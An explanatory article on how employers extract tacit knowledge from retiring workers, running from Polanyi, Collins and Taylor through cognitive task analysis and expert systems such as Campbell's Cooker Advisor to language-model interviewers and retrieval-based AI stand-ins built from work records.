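# Extracting tacit knowledge from retiring skilled workers to train replacements: methods, costs and effects on organisations

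## What tacit knowledge is and why employers try to record it

Tacit knowledge is what a person can do or judge but cannot fully put into words. One example is the kneading skill of the head baker at the Osaka International Hotel, which was reputed to make the best bread in Osaka. In the mid-1980s the electronics company Matsushita was developing a home bread-making machine and could not get it to knead dough properly. The baker could not explain his kneading in any systematic way, so Ikuko Tanaka, a software developer on the project, worked beside him as an apprentice. Although they used the same materials, her bread came out quite different from his. She learned by watching, copying and failing, and said afterwards that she did not think anyone could learn the skill without doing it. *Do we really understand tacit knowledge?* (Tsoukas, 2002) reprints this account by the management scholars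 Ikujiro Nonaka and Hirotaka Takeuchi.

Explicit knowledge is knowledge that someone has already stated in words, numbers, drawings or rules that others can use. A bread recipe is explicit, but a baker's sense of how the dough should feel is tacit, and the employer loses it when the baker leaves. Extraction is any organised effort by an employer to obtain a worker's know-how in a form that the employer can use without that worker. The user may be a trainee or a less experienced, lower-paid employee, and is increasingly an AI system.

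### Knowing more than one can tell

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, coined the term "tacit knowledge". His best-known statement of the idea, in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), is that "we can know more than we can tell". One of his standard examples was cycling. A cyclist stays upright by steering through a series of slight curves. For a given angle of lean, the curvature must be inversely proportional to the square of the speed, so at twice the speed the cyclist needs a quarter of the curvature. Most people who can cycle have never heard of this rule, and it would not help them much. As Tsoukas explains, a rule guides action only once the rider has absorbed it and stopped thinking about it, and this one leaves out many other things the rider responds to without knowing what they are.

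Polanyi traced the difficulty to two kinds of awareness. A carpenter driving a nail attends to the nail, which Polanyi called focal awareness. The carpenter also relies on the feeling of the hammer in the palm without attending to it, which Polanyi called subsidiary awareness. He held that nobody can have both kinds of awareness of the same thing at once. A pianist who starts to think about finger movements, for example, loses track of the piece. This makes it hard to interview experts about their skills, because the interviewer is asking them to focus on details they can use only while focusing on something else.

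Recognising things, like moving, relies on knowledge that people cannot fully put into words. Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, described a file of 550 slides of eyes, lips, chins and other features from which British police had witnesses assemble a suspect's face. The composite could serve only as one clue among others, though the same witness might pick out the right person at once in an identity parade. Physicians and taxonomists likewise learn the textbook signs of a disease or an insect, but need years of guided practice before they can use those signs to identify one.

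Polanyi argued that people can teach skills they cannot fully put into words, because the pupil makes an intelligent effort to follow the instruction and in doing so discovers something the teacher could not say. He accepted that motion studies, which break a skill into elementary movements, can identify some of its parts and be useful in training. But he thought them always incomplete, since a learner who has mastered the parts must still find the knack of coordinating them. On this view, even an accurate and useful record of a skill depends on the reader's own effort to discover what it leaves out.

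### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

Polanyi wrote mainly about what one person knows. The sociologist Harry Collins studied how knowledge passes between people, beginning with how scientists learned to build a new type of laser. He found that "tacit" covered three different situations, which he calls relational, somatic and collective in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*.

Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people have left unsaid, perhaps because they are keeping a secret or don't realise what the other person needs to hear. Much of what the laser builders had to learn from one another was of this kind. It can be written down, at least a bit at a time, so an employer who wants it needs good questions and a worker willing to answer them.

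Somatic tacit knowledge, such as how to balance on a bicycle or how dough should feel, depends on the human body and brain. Collins holds that science can in principle make it explicit. Interviews will yield little of it because workers cannot put it into words, so an employer has more to gain from cameras and sensors that measure what they do. These measurements may be more useful to an engineer than to a trainee. A full description of the forces in a baker's hands could help someone design a machine, but a new baker would still have to practise.

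Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a group, and people acquire it by living or working in that group. Staying upright on a bicycle takes somatic knowledge, but riding in traffic also takes collective knowledge of how other road users behave and what they expect. Collins points out that a machine can do much of a master baker's work, but judging how much a loaf may vary and still be acceptable takes collective knowledge. He says that nobody can make such knowledge explicit "as far as we can foresee", meaning that small advances on present understanding will not be enough. This is a problem for employers because a record of one worker captures how that worker applied a shared standard in the past, and the group may later change that standard.

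Stephen Turner, a philosopher of social science, disputes the collective category. In *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge* (2013), he argues that Collins confuses the collective with the social, and that evidence showing only interaction between individuals cannot establish that a group holds knowledge of its own. If Turner is right, an employer could hope to learn the shared standard by studying enough individuals and their dealings with one another, though a record of one person would not be enough on either Turner's or Collins's account.

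The three kinds usually occur together in real work, and Collins adds that they feel the same to someone who lacks them. A manager who hears a machinist say "I can't explain it" cannot tell from that alone whether the machinist is keeping a secret, relying on a physical skill, or applying a standard that the whole shop shares. Each kind calls for a different method, so the manager can easily choose the wrong one.

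### Whether tacit knowledge can be converted

The account of tacit knowledge most familiar to managers is more optimistic. *The Knowledge-Creating Company* (Nonaka and Takeuchi, 1995) describes four ways in which knowledge changes form inside a firm, with the bread machine as one of its main illustrations. In socialization, one person picks up tacit knowledge from another by observation and practice, as Tanaka did at the hotel. In externalization, someone puts tacit knowledge into concepts, models or metaphors, as Tanaka did when she told the engineers that the dough needed a "twisting stretch". In combination, people join one body of explicit knowledge to another, as the engineers did when they worked her phrase into their specifications and fitted ribs inside the case to hold the dough back as the propeller turned. In internalization, people absorb explicit knowledge until it becomes part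 of their own skill. The cycle then starts again at a higher level.

Tsoukas rejects the idea that tacit knowledge can be converted into explicit knowledge. He argues that Nonaka and Takeuchi treat tacit knowledge as a set of if-then statements that nobody has written down yet, whereas Tanaka learned to do something that no set of statements is equivalent to. She could name part of the technique, but the rest showed only in the bread she made. Details of the original story support him. The phrase "twisting stretch" did not convey the skill to people who had never touched dough, so Matsushita sent its engineers to the hotel to knead and bake as well. The team needed a year of trial and error before the machine reproduced the baker's stretching technique.

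To test the claim, Collins and his colleague Rodrigo Ribeiro made bread with and without a breadmaker and compared the actions each method required (*The bread-making machine*, 2007). They found that the machine mimics the mechanical side of only a few of the baker's actions. Its success otherwise depends on help from people whom a master baker does not need. They call the breadmaker a "social prosthesis", a device that works because others have rearranged the situation to fit it. Gourlay reviewed the evidence for all four modes in *Conceptualizing Knowledge Creation* (2006) and thought that simpler explanations could account for it.

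*Tacit Knowledge and Knowledge Conversion*, which Nonaka wrote with Georg von Krogh, defended his theory by arguing that tacit and explicit knowledge lie along a continuum, so a person can move some way from one towards the other. This claim is more modest than the popular version of the theory. Collins's division suggests that relational knowledge can easily be made more explicit, somatic knowledge can be with a lot of measurement, and collective knowledge hardly can be at all.

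The bread machine went on sale in 1987 and made acceptable bread in homes with no baker. Whether or not anyone had converted the baker's knowledge, the machine worked because its engineers changed the task and its owners did the remaining work. A record of a skilled worker's knowledge can likewise be good enough for an employer, provided that somebody supplies what it lacks.

### Polanyi's paradox and learning from examples

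For most of the history of computing, tacit knowledge also limited what could be automated. Autor (2014) explains in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* that a programmer had to understand every step of a task and write the steps down before a computer could do it. Bookkeeping and repetitive production work met that condition, and computers took over more of both as the cost of computation fell, by one estimate at least 1.7 trillion-fold since the days of calculation by hand. Cheaper computing did not help automate the many tasks that people can do but whose rules they cannot put into words, a problem Autor called "Polanyi's paradox".

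Machine learning lets developers train a system on examples instead of writing rules. They give it many situations together with what people did in them, and the system adjusts until its responses fit. In 2014 Autor presented this as something computer scientists were attempting, and thought the remaining difficulties immense. *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs* (Autor, 2024) describes AI as "remarkably effective at acquiring tacit knowledge".

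This means an employer can collect records of people's work, and no longer depends entirely on their ability to explain what they know, or even on their willingness to try. An inspector who cannot say why a weld looks wrong has still left a record of which welds she passed and which she rejected, and that record, together with photographs of the welds, is training material. Such records are called work traces, and they include the emails, chat messages, code, documents, screen activity, video and sensor readings that people produce by doing their jobs.

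Learning from examples also avoids Tsoukas's objection without refuting it, since nobody converts the inspector's knowledge into statements. The system stores what it has learned as a mass of numerical settings, and a trainee cannot become an inspector by reading them. This approach can even capture some of the knowledge in Collins's collective category. His usual example was language, whose rules no one has ever fully written out, and language models now write fluently after training on enormous amounts of people's writing. A single workplace leaves far less material, and only what somebody recorded. If the inspector also taps the weld and listens, the examples lack the sound unless a microphone is running. Such difficulties may be why Prakash (2026) still calls tacit knowledge the hardest requirement in *Architecting for the Knowledge You Can't Capture*, an article for people who build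 AI systems inside companies.

### Preserving knowledge and replacing people

Employers extract know-how for two purposes. Preservation means keeping knowledge the organisation would otherwise lose, as when the only person who can set up an old press is about to retire. Substitution means using workers' knowledge to do without them when they could have stayed. An interview or a folder of emails can serve either purpose, and an employer may start with one and gradually shift to the other.

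Whether a partial record is worth making depends on whether the employer wants to preserve the worker's knowledge or replace the worker. If the worker is leaving anyway, the knowledge would otherwise be lost, so recording a third of what the press setter knew may be well worth the effort. If the worker could have stayed, replacing them with the same record could leave the employer worse off, depending on how much the employer saves in pay and loses through mistakes caused by the missing knowledge.

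The savings can be large because scarce expertise is expensive. Autor compares air traffic controllers with crossing guards, who both prevent moving vehicles from hitting people. In 2022 the median controller in the United States earned $132,250 and the median guard $33,380. Autor attributes the gap to training, since most controllers could do a guard's job but not the reverse. If an employer could put part of a controller's judgement into a manual or a machine, it could choose from more people when hiring.

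Whether a person or an AI system takes over matters as much as the purpose. A less experienced person can already use their hands, speaks the same language as the expert, has a good deal of general understanding, and can ask a colleague about anything the notes leave out. An AI system can process more messages and logs than any trainee could read, but it cannot feel dough unless someone fits a sensor. Employers also combine the two, and Autor argues that AI could let people with basic professional training make decisions now reserved for doctors or lawyers. He presents this as a possibility, not a forecast, and warns that a tool can be dangerous when untrained people use it. Current practice ranges from South Korea's national programme for recording manual skill to the AI copies that some companies in China have made of departing staff.

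### Taylor's programme of 1911

The wish to move know-how from workers to management is much older than AI. In *Principles of Scientific Management* (1911), the American engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor observed that tradesmen had learned their methods by word of mouth or, almost unconsciously, by watching, and that practically nobody had analysed or described these methods. He called this traditional knowledge the "principal asset or possession of every tradesman", and noted that the managers of a works with 500 or 1,000 men in twenty to thirty trades lacked a large part of it.

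Frederick Taylor wanted managers to gather the knowledge, classify it and reduce it to rules and formulae. His method was to study the exact movements and tools of ten or fifteen men who were especially skilful at a job, preferably from different firms and parts of the country. An observer timed every movement with a stopwatch and picked out the quickest way of making it. Management then dropped the useless movements, joined the best ones into a single sequence, and taught it to everyone in the trade. In a passage that Autor quotes, Taylor describes the finished system, in which each man received written instructions for a task that management had planned at least a day ahead.

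Taylor's approach moved judgement from the tradesmen to the planning office, so the employer came to depend less on any one of them. This was hardly preservation, since the tradesmen were not about to retire and most of them kept working. Polanyi's remark about motion studies applies here: an observer with a stopwatch can time the movements but cannot see what prompts the worker to vary them. Autor argues that once mass-production jobs had been reduced to following rules, they were unusually easy for computers to take over.

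### Retirement, and how common the practice is

Employers who record know-how today usually give retirement as the reason, and demographic data partly support this. The youngest American baby boomers, born in 1964, can first claim a Social Security retirement pension at 62, in 2026, and a full one at 67, in 2031. Births in East and West Germany combined also peaked in 1964, at about 1.36 million, and that cohort reaches the statutory pension age of 67 in 2031. In Japan, everyone born in the postwar baby boom of 1947 to 1949 had already passed 75 by 2025. There are fewer young people to replace these generations. Autor points out that everyone who will turn thirty in 2053 has already been born, and expects rich countries to run out of workers before they run out of jobs unless immigration changes greatly.

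None of this measures lost knowledge, because some retirees leave behind colleagues who can do everything they did, and others practised a trade that no longer has customers. Consultancies give much bolder figures for the problem. Deloitte's *The $9 trillion knowledge exodus* warns that organisations could lose decades of knowledge as baby boomers retire, and recommends a five-step process for capturing it. Deloitte has a commercial interest here because it sells advice to companies, and the dollar figure in the title doesn't show how often a particular firm loses knowledge that it cannot relearn.

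There seems to be no good count of how many employers practise extraction, or of how many do it to preserve knowledge rather than to replace people. Labour statistics record who leaves work, but not ordinarily whether the employer interviewed them first or trained a model on their files. The activity also goes by many names, including exit interviews, succession planning, knowledge management and AI projects, so a survey about any one of them would miss much of the rest. Case reports and consultants' advice establish that extraction happens in many kinds of work, but they cannot be used to estimate the share of employers involved.

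## Asking experts what they know: interviews, task analysis and expert systems

The most direct way to obtain a worker's know-how is to ask for it, which is called elicitation. Methods include interviews, structured questioning and having people think aloud as they work. Workers who are simply asked to describe their job usually list the official steps in the official order, but mention few of the judgements that make those steps work. Cognitive task analysis is a family of structured interview and observation methods for finding those judgements and the cues that prompt them.

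### The critical decision method

The American psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues developed one of these methods, the critical decision method, in the 1980s while studying fire commanders. Experienced commanders rarely reported weighing options. They recognised a fire as a familiar kind, and so knew what to aim for, what to watch and how to respond as usual. *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making* (Klein and MacGregor, 1988) describes a commander who had to rescue an unconscious woman from an overpass. He first thought of the usual harness and realised it would not work, then rejected a second piece of equipment. He then thought through a rescue with a ladder belt and went ahead. Because he never compared the three, asking him for the pros and cons of each would have invited him to make up reasoning.

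The method starts from one real event, which the interviewer and the expert go through several times. Klein and MacGregor usually looked for an incident from the previous three months, although they found that people often remembered serious ones clearly even after a year or more. They looked for mistakes and for cases in which someone with less experience might have failed. The expert tells the whole story first, and the interviewer interrupts only to clear something up.

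Next they build a timeline of what happened, how long each part lasted and what the expert knew at each moment. The expert often draws a map too. Going back over the sequence exposes contradictions and brings back details that the expert left out the first time.

The interviewer then marks the decision points, the moments when the expert could have acted differently. These include moments when the expert saw only one option but a less experienced person might have chosen another. At each point the interviewer asks prepared questions, called probes, about what the expert saw or heard, what they thought was going on, what they were trying to achieve, what else they could have done and where a beginner would have gone wrong. Some probes cover hypothetical events, such as what would have followed if the expert had done nothing, and others cover similar cases in the past. One commander had moved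 a crowd back because he remembered a billboard that crashed into the street when its supports burned away, a reason he would not have found in any fire manual.

Finally, the interviewer writes up the incident and shows it to the expert. Klein and MacGregor report that experts were nearly always pleased with the accuracy of these accounts. Their approval is better evidence that an account is accurate than that it is complete, because an expert who forgot a detail in the interview can easily miss it again when reading.

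### An example from a chemical plant

In this invented case, Ruth is about to retire from a chemical plant, where she looks after the pumps that send cooling water to a reactor. When the interviewer asks for an event in which her experience mattered, she describes a night when one of the pumps began to fail. They work out the times together. At 02:10 the flow reading began to waver, though it stayed above the alarm limit. At 02:12 she walked down to the pump. By 02:15 she had heard it rattling and partly closed the valve on its outlet. At 02:20 she started the standby pump and shut down the failing one. She later found its inlet strainer full of leaves.

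The interviewer asks Ruth why she went to look when no alarm had sounded, and she says that the reading "didn't look right". The interviewer then asks what a normal fault looks like. Ruth explains that a bad sensor usually makes the reading jump or freeze, but this reading trembled while its average slowly fell, which suggested that the pump was short of water. When that happens, vapour bubbles form and collapse inside the pump, which causes the rattle and can wreck the machine. A beginner who sees the flow dropping will want to speed the pump up, but that makes it pull harder on the blocked inlet.

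When Ruth reads the draft she adds that a storm had blown leaves into the intake pond that afternoon, so she was already watching the flow. She had not mentioned it because everyone on the shift knew about the weather. This is relational tacit knowledge in Collins's sense, and it came out only because somebody showed her the draft. The finished table looks like this:

| Decision | Cues | What Ruth took them to mean | Alternative, and why she rejected it | Likely beginner's mistake |
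|---|---|---|---|---|
| 02:12: go and look at the pump | Storm that afternoon; reading trembles while its average falls | The pump is short of water | Wait for the alarm: the pump might be damaged by then | Blame the sensor and leave it for the day shift |
| 02:15: partly close the outlet valve | Rattle like gravel; outlet pressure swinging | Vapour bubbles are collapsing inside the pump | Leave the valve alone while starting the standby: the damage would continue | Speed the pump up to restore the flow |
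| 02:20: change pumps and keep the reactor running | Reactor temperature steady; standby pump has its own clean strainer | There is time to change over without losing cooling | Stop the reactor: necessary only if its temperature had started to rise | Stop the reactor at once, or keep nursing the failing pump |

A new operator could learn a good deal from this table, but "rattle like gravel" will mean more to someone who has stood beside a failing pump. The plant could add a sound recording. The table would also need many more incidents, since Ruth has dealt with other faults, and a description of the uneventful routine work. Klein and MacGregor warn that experts can favour vivid or recent events when choosing what to describe, because these come to mind more easily than ordinary ones.

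### Finding the cues and choosing the experts

Klein and MacGregor had the most difficulty finding out which cues commanders responded to. A commander who recognised a situation at once was often unaware of the cues, and could name them more easily when he had had time to deliberate. They had more success in a study of paramedics, from whom they collected cues for recognising heart attack victims before the standard symptoms appeared. They used the list as the basis for a training video.

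Recordings can help experts remember. In *Getting inside the expert's head* (Szulewski and Merrienboer, 2018), four experienced leaders of hospital trauma teams wore eye-tracking glasses during ten resuscitations. Afterwards, each leader watched the video from their glasses while answering questions about what they had been thinking. The video shows where the leader looked, so the interviewer can ask about a glance that the leader might not have thought to mention. It does not show why the leader looked there or whether what they saw affected the decision.

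Employers also have to decide whom to interview. Klein and MacGregor note that the best people may be too busy, that those who are less at ease with words may decline, and that rank and years of service are imperfect guides to skill. Different experts also remember different things. In surgery, the *Joint EAES-SAGES framework for developing procedure-specific surgical quality assessment tools* recommends a cognitive task analysis that typically involves more than 15 experts. In *Adapting Cognitive Task Analysis Methods*, Militello, Salwei and colleagues had 102 anaesthesiologists work through simulated emergencies before interviewing them. Simulation gives everyone the same incidents, which makes it easier to separate good practice from personal habit. An employer with only one retiring press setter has no other experts to compare, and may record that person's habits along with the skill.

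### How much experts leave out

Researchers have measured omissions most closely in surgery, where experts routinely explain procedures aloud to trainees. In *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008) filmed three colorectal surgeons, known as outstanding teachers, teaching a colonoscopy to junior doctors. The researchers told the surgeons to think aloud and be as thorough as possible. One researcher then interviewed each surgeon in detail and used the interviews to draw up a checklist of 26 essential steps and a list of decision points. The team counted a step as omitted if the surgeon had not mentioned it in the filmed lesson.

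The surgeons had mentioned 61%, 46% and 50% of the steps. When the researchers gave credit only for explaining how to carry out a step, the figures fell to 50%, 30% and 26%. For decisions, such as how hard a surgeon can push the instrument without causing harm, they were 43%, 25% and 38%. Sullivan and colleagues attribute the gaps to automation, in which long practice lets a skill run without conscious attention, so the expert can no longer report all its parts.

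That explanation is plausible, but other factors could also have affected the scores. The checklist included obtaining the patient's consent and making sure that the equipment worked, which a surgeon might skip in a lesson because they seem too obvious to mention. The researchers tried to allow for this by asking the surgeons afterwards to recall the whole procedure and anything they had missed, and report that even then nobody described everything. A more basic problem is that the checklist came from interviews with the same three surgeons, all conducted by one person. It leaves out anything that none of the three mentioned, so the study cannot show how much they knew in total.

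The often-quoted figure of about 70% for what experts leave out refers mainly to decisions. Clark, Pugh and colleagues (2012), in *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*, worked with ten trauma surgeons on the insertion of a femoral artery shunt, a temporary tube that restores blood flow to an injured leg. Surgeons who described the procedure from memory left out nearly 70% of the necessary decision steps. The standard used to judge their descriptions came from a structured interview with just one surgeon, and another surgeon then approved it.

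*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) reports a better test. Three surgeons were filmed teaching cricothyrotomy, an emergency cut through the front of the neck to open an airway, and the researchers recruited three others to help produce the reference list. On average the teachers left out 60% of the list: 10 of 14 items of clinical knowledge (71%), 14 of 27 actions (51%) and 3.6 of 5 decisions (73%). Because the list had only five decisions, each one changes a surgeon's score for decisions by 20 percentage points.

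In the same experiment, the three surgeons described an average of 44% of the 46 steps without prompting and 66% with the interviewer's prompts. An employer who relies on an exit interview in which the worker talks freely can therefore expect to miss a lot that a trained interviewer would find. But even with prompts, the surgeons left out about a third of the steps on average, and an employer with only one expert has nobody else to supply them.

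All this evidence comes from small groups of surgeons, and largely from one circle of researchers, since Clark and Sullivan worked together on both the 2008 and 2012 papers. The percentages may not hold for a machinist or a buyer, but they do support the more general point that an expert's description can be incomplete even when the expert is thorough and willing to help.

In a 2013 meta-analysis, Colby Tofel-Grehl and David Feldon examined whether fuller descriptions make for better training. They pooled studies comparing training based on cognitive task analysis with training whose content came from other sources. They found an average effect of 0.87 in Hedges's *g*, which measures the difference between two groups' average scores in standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average trainee taught from a task analysis would do better than about 81% of the comparison group.

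That is a large effect for a change in teaching material, but it comes from a fairly small number of studies and varied a great deal with the method of analysis and the kind of training. Part of it may reflect the care that went into the new courses. Sullivan and colleagues spent about 30 hours analysing one procedure, more than many instructors can give to preparing a lesson. The studies compared two groups of trainees, so an employer cannot tell from the result how close either group came to the expert.

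### Expert systems and Aldo Cimino

Interviews also supplied the knowledge for expert systems, an earlier generation of AI. An expert system is a program that gives advice in a narrow field by applying rules of the form "if this is the case, then conclude that". Specialists called knowledge engineers obtained the rules by talking to experts. In the 1980s companies hoped to use these systems to keep or copy scarce skill. Rhines (1985), in *Artificial Intelligence*, described the aim as capturing "all the knowledge accumulated by a human who has achieved mastery" in a field. He was a vice-president of Texas Instruments, which sold software for building expert systems.

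One of the best-known examples came from the Campbell Soup Company. Campbell sterilised its canned food in large cookers, and when one broke down the plant needed someone who could quickly find the fault. Aldo Cimino, one of the company's experts, was about to retire after 44 years. With help from Texas Instruments, Campbell turned this kind of expertise into a program called Cooker Advisor. (An alternative description has the system working out cooking times, but the surviving example of its rules concerns a breakdown.)

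Exhibition panels from the mid-1980s, preserved in the Computer History Museum's *Expert Systems*, give that rule in plain English. If the temperature at a certain cooling spray is wrong and the air signals into and out of its controller are correct, but the valve is closed, the program concludes that the valve is not working properly and tells the user to check the instruments and the air signal. The program worked backwards from a possible conclusion, looking for facts that would support it. This design allowed a relatively small set of rules, whereas expert systems generally held hundreds or thousands.

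The rule shows that the technology suited knowledge that could be expressed as named instrument readings and valve positions, joined by simple logic. Any good technician could follow the rule. If Cimino could also tell from a sound or a smell that a cooker was about to give trouble, the program could use that knowledge only if someone had included a question about it and a person at the cooker noticed the sign and typed in an answer.

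Campbell began the project to preserve Cimino's knowledge, since he was leaving anyway, but also meant the system to take the place of a successor. Oravec notes in *Canning Knowledge* that the company reportedly built it instead of training skilled apprentices. An apprentice would have kept learning as the plants bought new equipment, whereas somebody had to rewrite the program's rules. Oravec also criticises the approach for treating expertise as belonging to one person, when colleagues together build up much of the knowledge that keeps a workplace running.

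The panels present Cooker Advisor as one of several hundred expert systems in industrial use, and it became a standard success story, though Oravec puts the word "successful" in quotation marks. There is little evidence about its later years. A proper assessment would need to cover how often it found the right fault after Cimino had gone and how long the plants kept its rules up to date, and publicity from the time of its launch cannot show either.

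Another system in the exhibition, NASA's NAVEX, shows how the same technique could be used to replace workers. It monitored the console that controllers used to track the space shuttle on its return to Earth. With NAVEX, one operator could do a job that had needed three, and do it faster and with more data. The description gives no indication that the other two operators were about to retire.

### The knowledge acquisition bottleneck

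Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist and leading promoter of expert systems, held that these programs got their power far more from the knowledge they contained than from how they reasoned with it. If so, the slowest part of building one is getting the knowledge out of people, which Feigenbaum called the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. The knowledge engineer had to learn enough of the trade to ask sensible questions, turn the answers into rules, and test the rules on real cases. Whenever the program gave a wrong answer, the expert had to explain what was missing. New rules could also interfere with older ones, so the work often became harder as the system grew, and faster computers did little to shorten it.

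Experts' limited time contributed to the bottleneck, and better tools and more interviewers could ease that problem to some extent. Another problem was that experts may not think in rules at all. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that people use rules when they are learning a skill and later come to recognise situations directly, much as Klein's fire commanders did. *Computer Chronicles Revisited 55* recounts a 1986 television programme on which he said that expert systems performed about 80% or 90% as well as the experts and that developers should call them "competent systems". He thought it was a mistake to expect that working harder on the rules would close the remaining gap.

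Dreyfus's percentages were an impression and would not apply equally to every task. He also accepted that competence was valuable. If the missing 10% or 20% only makes diagnosis slightly slower, a competent system may be good enough for an employer, but if the system misses the rare fault that destroys a cooker, the employer has lost the expertise it most needed.

Some people saw the limits of expert systems early. Chang (1983), writing with two other consultants for a British business audience, judged that the systems were still primitive and would not revolutionise data processing within five years. Klein and MacGregor describe a sponsor who was considering an expert system for data analysts but abandoned the project after reading short case studies of how the analysts worked. The interviews were useful because they showed that the analysts' knowledge would not fit the program.

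According to the encyclopedia article *Expert system*, companies that used expert systems had at least as much trouble connecting them to other software, giving them access to large databases and making them run fast enough as they had acquiring the experts' knowledge. Any large computer system presents these difficulties, and better interviews with experts would not have solved them.

### Language models as interviewers

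Language models remove one part of the bottleneck, because nobody has to turn an expert's answers into formal rules. A model can interview a whole department at once, write up the conversations in ordinary prose and point out gaps. It could also ask the short list of questions used in the critical decision method, which a worker can answer at any hour. But a model trained on textbook explanations of a rattling pump may fill a gap in Ruth's account with what operators usually do, hiding that she never answered the question.

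Zuin, Mastelini and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts*, tested an AI interviewer in simulated companies. It had to describe what each column in a database table meant, what type of data it held and how the columns related to one another. The interviewer began by asking a junior employee a question. It then rewrote its description, scored it out of ten, listed what was missing, and decided whether to go on or try someone else. If an employee suggested a colleague who might know more, the interviewer went to that colleague next.

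The employees were also language models. The researchers gave one of them, "patient zero", complete knowledge of the table, and used a model of how diseases spread to distribute pieces of that knowledge among the others. They ran 864 simulations, varying the number of staff (from 20 to 200), the layers of management and the number of informal contacts. The interviewer achieved what they call full-knowledge recall in 820 simulations (94.9%).

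This result is weaker than it seems, because a run counted as full recall if the final description mentioned every column, even if it explained them poorly, and the interviewer had known the table's columns from the start. Language models that compared the descriptions with the originals gave them 4.37 out of 5 for faithfulness but only 2.65 for coherence. When the interviewer could see the correct description, it lowered its average score for its own work from 7.43 to 6.75.

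In companies of 200 people, the interviewer reached patient zero, the original source of the knowledge, in only 14% of runs, but the quality of its descriptions was almost unrelated to whether it did. It could piece the answer together from people who each knew a part. That would help an employer whose only specialist has already left, provided the specialist had told colleagues enough.

Despite the paper's title, the simulation contained hardly any tacit knowledge. Each simulated employee received its share of the facts in writing, so everything the interviewer looked for was already in words. The task was hard because the facts were scattered, which is a common and expensive problem in real companies but a different one from the baker's or the fire commander's. The simulated staff also had no jobs to protect. GPT-4o mini, which generated both sides of the conversation, is far weaker than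 the models available in late 2026. A newer model would probably ask better questions, but real experts still could not simply look up what they know.

Zuin and colleagues have begun using the interviewer with real employees at Kunumi, which funded their work, and report better documentation as a preliminary result. A firmer test would have a language model and a trained human interviewer question comparable groups of experts, and would score both against a list drawn up with the help of other experts, as in the cricothyrotomy experiment.

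## Building an AI stand-in from a worker's files, messages and screen activity

An interview takes up an expert's time and captures only what the expert remembers to mention. Most office workers also leave years of emails, documents and other records of their work on their employer's computers, and the employer can keep using these records after the worker leaves. Some employers use them to build an AI stand-in, a system set up to answer questions or do tasks as a particular worker would have.

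### From work traces to an answer

*Expert Mind* (Cervera, 2026) describes a design for an AI stand-in in the energy industry, where many experienced engineers are close to retirement. The design combines existing files with new interviews and covers every step from collecting the material to answering a question.

Expert Mind would first collect technical reports, emails, procedures with margin notes and entries from internal knowledge bases. Experts would also give structured interviews of 60 to 90 minutes each and think aloud while working on real or simulated problems.

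Software then cleans the material by transcribing the recordings, putting all the text into a common format and removing personal information. Removing personal information can also remove know-how. If an engineer wrote "check with Omar before restarting", deleting the name protects Omar's privacy, but the reader no longer knows whom to ask.

Next, a language model extracts four kinds of item from the text: facts, rules of thumb for making decisions, signs that something is abnormal, and lessons from past work. Each item gets a confidence score based on how well other documents support it. This is a sensible guard against error, but it gives low scores to the knowledge that is hardest to replace. Dozens of documents may confirm a pump's normal pressure, while only one email mentions the fault that a retiring engineer saw once in thirty years.

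The expert checks every item before it goes into the database. Cervera calls this step essential because anything the language model made up could otherwise appear in later answers. The check also requires the employer to start while the expert is still there and willing to help. An employer who builds a stand-in from the files of someone who has already left has to skip the check or ask a colleague who may know less.

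To store an item, the system converts it into an embedding, a long list of numbers calculated so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. It keeps the source, date, type, subject and confidence score alongside. When somebody asks a question, the system converts that into a list of numbers as well and looks for the stored items closest to it. A common measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, treated as arrows in a space with many dimensions:

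similarity(q, p) = (q · p) / (‖q‖ ‖p‖)

Here q is the question, p is a stored passage, q · p is the sum of the products of their matching numbers, and ‖q‖ and ‖p‖ are the lengths of the arrows. A value of 1 means the arrows point the same way, and a value near 0 means the passage has little to do with the question. In a step called retrieval, the system picks a fixed number of the closest passages and gives them to a language model. The model then writes an answer and cites the passages it used. A company could also let the model act on what it finds, for example by opening a repair order, but mistakes would then be harder to catch.

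Suppose the chemical plant has stored its interview with Ruth, the operator who noticed a failing pump before the alarm sounded. A new operator types: "Cooling flow is trembling and slowly dropping. Is it the sensor?" This wording is close to Ruth's, so the system should find her explanation that a bad sensor usually makes the reading jump or freeze. But an operator who has already blamed the pump's speed might ask how to increase it. Ruth would have said that this was the wrong question, but the system could match it to the manual's page on speed settings and give an accurate, properly cited answer that leads the operator to damage the pump.

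Cervera reports targets for Expert Mind but no results, so nobody knows yet how well it would work. The targets are for experts to judge more than 85% of its answers accurate and need to correct fewer than 10%. Cervera also aims to cut training time for new staff by at least 20% and the time senior engineers spend on consultations by at least 15%. The accuracy target is based partly on other retrieval systems that answered questions in specialised fields. Cervera plans a pilot with five to ten people.

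The pilot could meet the accuracy target without being tested on many rare faults. In the main test, the original expert rates a sample of answers on a five-point scale, and if the sample came from everyday questions, few would involve rare faults. Cervera also accepts that experts who explain themselves poorly will contribute less, and that the design leaves out knowledge that arises from people working together. Much of what Collins calls collective tacit knowledge would therefore be missing.

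### Retrieval, skill files and training

Retrieval suits large and varied collections. A retrieval system can hold thousands of passages, including a report on a fault that happened only once, and users can check the source of an answer. Corrections are easy because someone can replace or delete a passage and the next answer will reflect the change. Cervera chose retrieval partly because it allows updates without retraining the model.

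Its weakness is that workers often record what they did but not why. Ruth's log for the night of the pump failure might contain only "02:20, changed to standby pump, strainer blocked". If a trainee asks why she went to look before the alarm, retrieval can find the entry but not her reason. The language model may then invent a plausible reason, such as a routine inspection, and cite the log as its source, which makes the invention look like a documented fact.

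A skill file is a set of written instructions and reference material that an AI agent loads for a particular kind of task. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) introduced the format, a folder that may also contain scripts (small programs the agent can run). Anthropic made it an open standard in December 2025. A skill file for Ruth's pumps could tell the agent to check the weather, plot the average flow over the last ten minutes and never recommend a higher speed until someone has inspected the strainer. The agent has this procedure from the start, so the warning does not depend on how the operator words the question, as it would with a database of passages.

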